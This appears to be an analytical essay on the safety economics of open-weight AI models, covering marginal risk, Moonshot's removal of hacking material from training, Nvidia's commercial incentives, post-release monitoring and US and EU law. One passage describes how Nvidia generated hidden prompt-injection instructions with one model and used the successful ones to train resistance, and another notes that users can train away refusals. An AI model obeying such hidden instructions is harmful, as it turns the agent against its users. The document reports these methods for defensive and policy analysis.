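Suppose criminals with existing tools carry out 100 successful cyberattacks a year, and a new open model would raise the number to 130. The marginal risk is 30 attacks a year. If defenders could use the same model to prevent 12 attacks a year, the marginal risk falls to 18. If another developer would publish an equally capable model four months later anyway, the first release adds only four months of that risk, or about 6 attacks in total.

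An open model's ability to answer a dangerous question is not enough reason to withhold its weights if the answer is in a library book. But the fact that dangerous tools already exist doesn't justify releasing a model that makes them much cheaper or easier to use.

Judging each release by its marginal risk can miss a large combined risk when each developer treats everyone else's releases as inevitable. In the example, two developers could each publish because the other was about to, and each could truthfully say that its own release added only 6 attacks. But if neither published, there would be 18 fewer attacks every year. For an engineered pandemic, even a four-month difference could matter, because a single attack might be catastrophic.

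#### Compared with what?

The answer depends heavily on which existing tools count as already available. If a developer compares its open model with the best closed models, the release will look safer than it is. Those closed models are usually more capable, but they have safeguards and their developers can close accounts, so an attacker can't use them as freely as a downloaded model.

The best open model already available is usually a better baseline. By that standard, GLM-5.3 posed a large marginal risk of hacking in August, because Kimi K3 was far behind the leading closed models on the tests in July. A second open model as capable as GLM-5.3 would add much less risk.

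Nathan Lambert argues that critics exaggerate what weights alone can do. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, he says an attacker also needs computing power and supporting software to get real results from a model. The computing power needed is a bigger obstacle with some models than others. At four bits per weight, K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1,400 gigabytes, while GLM-5.3's 320 billion take up about 160, which fits on a single rented server.

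#### Have attackers used them?

By October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco reports that Lambert considers this a reason to doubt the calls for banning open models. The lack of known attacks is evidence against the prediction that such a release would immediately cause a disaster, but it is weak evidence about what will happen over several years. A month is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, particularly if it ran on a private machine.

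Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, takes the danger from open models seriously but disagrees with the focus on denying attackers access. He expects attackers to use these models to secretly find unknown software flaws and to run long romance and investment scams with little human supervision. Mishcon de Reya similarly thinks closed weights may buy time but won't change the long-term outcome, so institutions should build systems that stay secure even when attackers have capable AI.

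This argument is persuasive for hacking. The gap of four to seven months is too short for closed weights to be the main defense, though long enough to fix many flaws if defenders get access first. The argument is harder to apply to biology, where a society would need vaccine factories and stockpiles of protective equipment instead of software updates.

### Can developers remove the dangerous knowledge?

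Training a model to refuse harmful requests leaves the underlying abilities in its weights, where users can recover them. A developer can instead try to prevent those abilities from developing by removing dangerous material from the training data. If this worked well, open models could keep most of their benefits without some of the worst risks.

In October 2026, Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3 (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The company had noticed that its models got better at hacking as it trained them longer. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks among the exercises the model learned from by trial and error. Moonshot removed both before the open release but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

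It then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as Linux. The model received the program's source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. Moonshot also tested a version trained without the removal. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores for two other open models on the same test:

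| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The extra training would have raised the score by 57 percentage points over K3, and removing the material reduced that gain by less than 10 points. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. However, the removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%.

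Moonshot said it aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). It justified releasing K3.1 Pro by saying the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Those closed models are the more lenient of the two baselines because they have safeguards that their developers control.

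But the removal matters more when K3.1 Pro is compared with other open models. K3.1 Pro scored lower than DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, but would have scored higher without the removal. On this test, a fairly modest reduction was enough to keep Moonshot from giving attackers a better tool than they could already download. The test was Moonshot's own, so the ranking might be different on another one.

Hacking ability may be especially hard to remove. Taking control of a program requires much of the same knowledge as writing or repairing one, and Moonshot wanted K3.1 Pro to be excellent at programming. Dangerous biology may be easier to separate from the other knowledge a model needs, but Moonshot's experiment didn't test that. Users can also train an open model on the missing material later, but this takes more data, skill and computing power than removing a refusal. Leaving the material out would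 therefore hinder amateurs more than governments or well-funded criminal groups.

Amodei also mentioned research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separate modules, which he thought might make open weights safer.

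## How does a chipmaker's interest bear on the safety arguments?

Nvidia would profit from free models even if they made the world more dangerous, and closed developers would profit from restrictions on those models even if the restrictions protected nobody. These interests don't show who is right about safety, but they do affect what each company releases, how hard it looks for dangers and which rules it supports.

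### What can an interest show?

Nvidia's interest in selling chips doesn't affect whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. But most people can't check a safety claim themselves and have to rely partly on who makes it, so it matters whether Nvidia would make the claim even if it were false.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that open weights make AI safer, and then learns that Nvidia has signed a letter saying so. If Nvidia had a 95% chance of signing if the claim were true and a 90% chance if it were false, the signature should raise the estimate only to 51%. A statement against the speaker's interest is much stronger evidence. If a company had a 60% chance of admitting something if it were true and a 10% chance if it were false, the admission should raise a 50% estimate to 86%.

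Some of the most useful statements are therefore concessions. By signing the July letter, Nvidia accepted that developers lose control of weights they release. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), which describes how Nvidia assesses dangerous models, states that there are fewer ways to reduce the risk once people can download a model. On the other side, Dario Amodei called harmless open-weight models a public good, although they compete with Anthropic's products.

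#### Who gains from which proposal?

Forlini (2026) argued in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that everyone who spoke against a ban in July had a business reason to prevent one. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and it may need new customers as OpenAI and Anthropic develop or buy other chips. Replit, whose coding platform runs on other companies' models, wants those models to be cheap. OpenAI may have worried about the government deciding which models companies can sell. The Trump administration had effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market temporarily in June over security concerns, and OpenAI had worked closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol.

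Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would gain most from a crackdown and that none of them had signed the letter. Within days, OpenAI and Google signed it. Companies usually have several interests, so predicting their positions from just one is risky. OpenAI sells closed models, but it also publishes open-weight ones and doesn't want the government to hold up its releases.

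The table applies the same check to both sides' claims and proposals.

| Claim or proposal | Main supporter | How it suits the supporter | What would help to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide access helps defenders | Nvidia and the other signatories | More free models, more demand for chips | Attacks prevented and attacks made possible after a major release |
| More computing power for startups and researchers | The same | Nvidia sells most of the chips | What recipients of earlier programs produced |
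| Wide access may help attackers more | Anthropic | Limits would weaken cheap competitors | Tests of models without their safeguards |
| Mandatory tests for all capable models | Anthropic | It already runs such tests, while some competitors would have to start | Whether test results predict real misuse |
| No powerful chips for China | Anthropic | Slower Chinese competitors | China's own chip production and the progress of its models |

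Nvidia's and Anthropic's interests conflict most directly over chip exports. Amodei argued on Anthropic's website that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, because it can make only a limited number itself. He added that fewer chips would slow the training of dangerous models that American law can't reach. If the government restricted exports as he advises, Nvidia would lose sales and Anthropic would face weaker competition. Both companies have a stake in the debate, but outsiders can study China's chip production without relying on either.

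### Other people bear most of the harm

Nvidia can gain from a release whatever people do with the model, since attackers and defenders both need chips. Most of the harm from misuse would fall on people who have nothing to do with Nvidia. Let P be Nvidia's extra profit from a release, B the benefit to everyone else, H the expected harm and x the share of that harm that Nvidia would bear. The release is profitable for Nvidia if

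P > xH

but it is good for society only if

P + B > H

Suppose P is 10, B is 30 and x is 5%. The release is good for society as long as the harm is below 40, but Nvidia profits from it until the harm reaches 200. If the harm is between 40 and 200, Nvidia has a financial reason to release a model that does more harm than good.

Closed developers also wouldn't pay for most of the damage if criminals misused Claude or GPT, but they can still reduce the harm after release.

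By the same reasoning, Nvidia may release too few useful models. If a fairly harmless model cost 15 to make, earned Nvidia 10, brought everyone else 30 and caused harm of 5, society would gain 20 but Nvidia would lose 5. Nvidia's interest is therefore a reason to expect too much openness only for models that are both profitable to Nvidia and dangerous.

Reputation, liability and regulation all raise x. Nvidia could lose business with banks, hospitals and governments if investigators traced an attack to Nemotron. The American government also decides whether Nvidia may sell its better chips to China, so it could easily punish the company for a reckless release.

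Nvidia has more to lose from a disaster than most developers of open models. If a catastrophe led governments to restrict AI and Nvidia's operating profit fell by 10%, the company would lose about $31 billion a year at its current rate. A startup could lose no more than its total value. This should make Nvidia careful about anything that could cause a pandemic, but it does little to discourage releases that lead to many small frauds, such as romance scams, because no government would shut down data centers over a rise in them.

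### Who can watch for misuse?

A developer that earns nothing when people use its model may have less reason to monitor its users. But payment can discourage monitoring, since closing an account means losing a customer. Anthropic and OpenAI probably monitor their users mainly because misuse could damage their reputation or lead the government to stop sales. Their bigger advantage over developers of open models is that they can see users' requests.

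Nvidia can see requests too, but only on its own hosting service, where users need an account. It lists 18 other companies that host Nemotron, besides the large cloud providers. Each of them could record use, limit the number of requests, and filter prompts and outputs. But hosts of open models compete on price and have little room for extra costs, and a customer blocked by one host can try another.

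A user can also run the models without a host. According to the model card for Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA (2026)), the four-bit version needs at least four B200 chips. At the price Vultr charged in July, renting four would cost $14 an hour. The cloud company would know who was paying but wouldn't normally read the requests. Nvidia's smaller models run on a good PC, where nobody else would know they were being used.

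One example in Simkin and colleagues' paper shows how much depends on control after release. Nvidia scores each hazard from 1 to 64, using the formula

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

where hazards that are harder to detect or predict score higher. In the example, a model that could spread disinformation starts at 49. Three controls bring the score down to 5: blocking harmful prompts, limiting the number of requests and adding a hidden watermark to the output. Someone who runs the weights privately can leave out all three, so for that person the score could still be 49.

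Nvidia can also work on safety before release. For Ultra, it prepared about 135,000 training examples of safe behavior in seven languages, according to its technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). It also trained the model to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that an AI agent will read. Nvidia had one of its models write hidden instructions and revise them until another model followed them. It then used the successful attacks to train a version of Ultra, which passed only if it didn't follow the hidden instructions.

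This training protects a company from outsiders who try to take over its agent. It does little to stop a user who wants to cause harm, because that user gives the instructions and can train away any refusals. Nvidia also gives away a filter model that checks text and images for 24 categories of harmful content, but each user decides whether to install it.

Rules for hosts and cloud companies could partly make up for Nvidia's lack of control. Simkin and colleagues suggest identity checks for users who need a lot of output. If governments required every company that rents out many AI chips to run these checks, large-scale misuse would be harder to hide. The checks wouldn't cover people using their own machines, and they would be ineffective if some countries didn't take part.

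### Do free models make the labs hurry?

A lab can charge the most for a new model before a similar one is available for free. Suppose it delays a release by one month for safety tests, and an equally good open model will come out on a fixed date. If the lab would otherwise have had a lead of 16 months, about as long as open models took to catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the delay uses up 6% of that time. If the lead would have been four months, the delay uses up 25%. As open models improve and leads shrink, a safety delay therefore takes up a larger share of the time when the lab can charge the most.

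This calculation probably exaggerates the pressure, because developers of open models learn from closed ones. If Moonshot needs Claude's output to train its next model, a delay at Anthropic delays Moonshot too. Closed developers also compete with each other for customers who want the best model, and no open model is good enough for those customers yet.

Lower profits could also reduce safety budgets. A lab with less money might cut safety work that doesn't seem to bring in customers, but it might also protect that work because large companies won't buy a model they don't trust. There don't seem to be public figures on how labs' safety spending responds to cheap competitors.

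Nvidia contributes little to this pressure, since the open models closest to the frontier are Chinese. It also finances some of the labs under pressure. According to Forlini, Nvidia invested $5 billion in July in Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the deal gives the lab access to ten times as much computing power.

#### Power and outside research

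Free models also have safety benefits that partly offset this pressure, because they give governments, universities and small companies an alternative to a few closed developers. But if cheap models moved profit from labs to Nvidia, power over AI would shift from the model layer to chips, where Nvidia already has fewer serious rivals than OpenAI or Anthropic does in models. The July letter claimed that open weights also increase competition in chips, but that is true only if the models run well on other companies' hardware.

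Outside researchers get more from Nvidia than from most developers. With Ultra, Nvidia released the base model, the finished model, a model that scores answers during training, and much of the data. Researchers can compare the base and finished models to see what safety training changed, or test whether removing certain data also removes a dangerous ability. This helps safety research, but researchers could do much of this work with smaller and less dangerous models.

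### Would Nvidia lose much by staying behind?

In the worked example, the chipmaker gains about two thirds as much from a free model with a quality gap of 10 as it would from one of equal quality. Nvidia could therefore get most of the commercial benefit without publishing the most capable weights, and a limit on only the most dangerous models might cost it little.

How much a safety limit would reduce a chipmaker's profit depends on whether the dangerous abilities it removes are also valuable to customers. Few customers need a model that can help make a virus more infectious, so removing that ability would hardly change the quality gap. But hacking ability is hard to separate from programming ability, which is one of the main things companies pay for. If a limit on hacking made free models worse at programming and raised the gap from 10 to 15, the chipmaker's profit in the example would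 fall by 11%, from 2,025 to 1,806, which is not a small loss for a company of Nvidia's size.

The example also shows that Nvidia should care more about limits on the best free model than about limits on Nemotron. As long as Moonshot or Z.ai publishes something better, holding Nemotron back hardly changes the labs' prices. A worldwide limit would affect every open model and cost Nvidia more.

Nvidia's ambitions are a reason to doubt that it will settle for staying behind the frontier. In August 2025, Simkin and colleagues wrote that Nvidia had no frontier models under development. They define a frontier model narrowly, as a general-purpose model that surpasses the most advanced existing models. Less than a year later, Nvidia described Ultra as "frontier-scale", and it now promises "frontier accuracy" for Nemotron 4 Super in tasks such as coding and office work.

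These phrases are partly marketing, and Ultra was well behind the best models. But if the largest Nemotron 4 model matches the best open models, as Nvidia reportedly intends, it may also match their hacking ability. Cybersecurity companies have joined the Nemotron Coalition and are contributing data and expertise, which should make the models more useful to defenders but could also make them better at attacks.

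The narrow definition of a frontier model could also cause a problem, because a model can trail the best closed models and still be the most dangerous one that anyone can download. Under Nvidia's procedure, a frontier model falls into the highest of five risk categories, and an independent committee has to approve its risk assessment. Simkin and colleagues give Nvidia's own AI ethics committee as an example of such a committee. GLM-5.3 alarmed security experts in August, but it wouldn't have counted as a frontier model because it didn't go beyond the best closed models.

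Other parts of the procedure may catch such a model. Nvidia scores each model on its intended use, its abilities and how independently it acts, and the highest score determines its category. A general-purpose model for agents would seem to belong in one of the top two categories, but the second-highest requires approval only from the head of the business unit, who may also be responsible for the product's success.

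### Which laws reach Nvidia?

Laws for advanced AI often use the amount of computing that went into training to decide which models are covered. A common estimate is

operations = 6 × active weights × training tokens

Active weights are those the model uses to process a given token. Training takes about six calculations per active weight for each token, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it. The last row of the table is a guess at the largest Nemotron 4 model. It assumes that a tenth of the model's trillion weights are active and that Nvidia trains it on as many tokens as Super.

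| Model | Active weights | Training tokens | Operations | Compared with 10^25 | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 12 billion | 25 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 | 18% | 1.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10^24 | 66% | 6.6% |
| Largest Nemotron 4 (guess) | 100 billion | 25 trillion | 1.5 × 10^25 | 150% | 15% |

The estimates cover only the main training run. For Ultra, training on long documents and on example answers added about 100 billion tokens, or half a percent. Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own scored attempts, added more. In each step of the main reinforcement learning stage, Ultra wrote 8,192 answers of up to 64,000 tokens. Even if every answer had been the maximum length, Nvidia would have needed almost 15,000 steps to bring the total to 10^25. Nvidia also trained more than ten specialized versions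 of the model to teach the final one, and a regulator might count those too. Ultra is therefore probably below 10^25, but not by a huge margin.

Nvidia would have crossed that line if it had trained Ultra on a little over 30 trillion tokens. The technical report gives training instability as the reason for stopping at 20 trillion.

#### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow in January 2027. Their main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

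Nvidia easily meets the revenue condition. SB 53 counts a company's total revenue, not just its revenue from AI models, and Nvidia takes in $500 million in less than half a day. But its published models are far below the computing threshold. Ultra would have needed about 15 times as much computing to reach it, and even the guess for Nemotron 4 is only 15% of it. Unless Nvidia has trained something much larger in private, neither law's main duties apply to it.

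SB 53 has no exemption for open weights, so Nvidia is outside the law only because of its threshold of 10^26 training operations. That threshold would probably also miss the open models that caused the most concern in 2026, even if their developers were in California. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token and would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. GLM-5.3 would have needed more than 50 trillion even if it used all 320 billion of its weights for each token.

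The amount of computing used to train a model is a poor measure of its danger, partly because a model can learn from another model's output with little computing. Nvidia trained one of Ultra's specialized teachers on 40 billion tokens, 0.2% as many as in Ultra's main training run. Most of them were solutions written by DeepSeek's V4 models. Nvidia then used some reinforcement learning. The teacher's score on a set of hard competition mathematics problems rose from 68.9 to 85.4.

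Simkin and colleagues prefer their own criteria to thresholds based on computing power. Their view suits a company that doesn't want more regulation, but these examples suggest they are right that the thresholds are weak.

Even if the laws did apply, the fines would hardly matter to Nvidia. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, about two minutes of Nvidia's operating profit. Bad publicity would be a much stronger reason to comply.

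#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, including Super and Ultra. Developers normally have to prepare technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models. Developers of open-source models are exempt from these duties but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Qiu and colleagues note that the exemption doesn't apply to open-source products that make money. It isn't clear that this condition rules out Nvidia, which gives away the weights and earns its money from chips. Nvidia also sells NIM, its packaged version of the models, but customers can use the weights without it. Nvidia therefore has a good case for the exemption, though a regulator could disagree.

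The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. Their developers must test for and reduce serious dangers, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. Ultra probably falls just below the threshold. The largest Nemotron 4 model would probably exceed it, so Nvidia may face these duties in Europe long before it faces similar ones in California.

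European fines would also matter more, because they can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, including revenue from chips. At the October quarter's rate of revenue, the maximum fine for Nvidia would be almost $14 billion, more than the company could plausibly earn from many of its free models.

### Testing before release

Nvidia published little about how people might misuse its largest model, Ultra. The main evaluation section of Ultra's technical report covers agent work, reasoning, conversation, long documents and languages. It doesn't include tests of whether the model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, although Simkin and colleagues had named WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. In the model card, Nvidia refers to separate safety pages and asks companies that use the model to deal with unforeseen misuse themselves.

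On December 1, Nvidia announced the Model Risk Bench, a tool that helps businesses assess and reduce the risks of AI models. Microsoft and other companies contributed to it. It could help a bank choose a safe model, but customers test a model after its weights are already public.

Mandatory tests before release would cost Nvidia little money, and they would change its incentives mainly if a bad result could stop a release. Nvidia would then have a reason to leave dangerous material out of the training data, because it couldn't rely on monitoring to make an open model pass.

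The two sides of the July dispute may disagree less than they appear to. The letter's signatories wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wanted to use tests to determine which models are dangerous. If a test result counts as demonstrating a harm, both sides could accept the same rule. If only an actual attack counts, protections would come too late for models whose weights are already public.

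Rules that apply only to closed models would push developers toward openness. In Qiu and colleagues' theory, a developer pays a fixed penalty if its model isn't open enough to qualify for an exemption. A larger penalty can make openness more attractive, depending on the model's initial quality. The Trump administration planned a nominally voluntary review of companies' most advanced models before release, but exempted open models. A lab undecided about publishing its weights could avoid the review by publishing them. This exemption wouldn't change much for Nvidia, which already has a commercial reason to publish.

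### Would liability help?

Making developers pay for some of the harm their models cause would raise x, the share of the harm that Nvidia bears. In the earlier example, Nvidia's interest matches society's when x equals its share of the total benefit:

x = P / (P + B) = 10 / 40 = 25%

If Nvidia had to pay for all the harm, it would release the model only if the harm was below 10, although society would gain from the release if the harm was below 40. Full liability could therefore prevent useful releases. This problem is worse for open models than for closed ones, because the developer of an open model usually keeps less of the benefit.

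Courts couldn't calculate such a percentage in practice. A more realistic rule would make developers liable if they skipped reasonable tests or ignored the results. Nvidia could then protect itself by testing carefully, and it would have a reason to publish what it found.

A victim would still have to show that the attacker used Nemotron and that the attack would have failed without it. Several people might also have made small changes to the model before the attacker used it. Nvidia's license makes users responsible for their own use, but a victim who never accepted the license wouldn't be bound by it. Nvidia is also rich enough to be worth suing, so liability would probably affect it more than a small developer that would go bankrupt or a Chinese one that American courts can't easily reach.

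### What would limits on Chinese models do?

Limits on Chinese models would hurt Nvidia's chip business in the short run but would give Nvidia a much stronger reason to build capable open models itself.

Suppose a Chinese model has a quality gap of 10 and the best Nemotron model has a gap of 20. While customers can use the Chinese model, the chipmaker in the worked example makes a profit of 2,025 and the lab makes 450. If the government bans the Chinese model, Nemotron becomes the best free model, the chipmaker's profit falls to 1,600, and the lab's rises to 800. This fits Nvidia's opposition to a ban. OpenAI and Google also opposed one, even though the lab in the example gains from it.

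Before the ban, improving Nemotron until its gap was also 10 would have added nothing to chip profit, because a free model of that quality already existed. After the ban, the same improvement would add 425. A government that banned Chinese models for safety reasons could therefore end up with an equally capable American model that anyone, including a criminal abroad, could download.

That might still be an improvement. American companies would worry less about hidden backdoors, and the government could require Nvidia to test the model before releasing it, which it can't require of Moonshot. But it would need a new law to do so, since even a Nemotron 4 with a trillion weights would probably stay far below the thresholds in California's and New York's laws.
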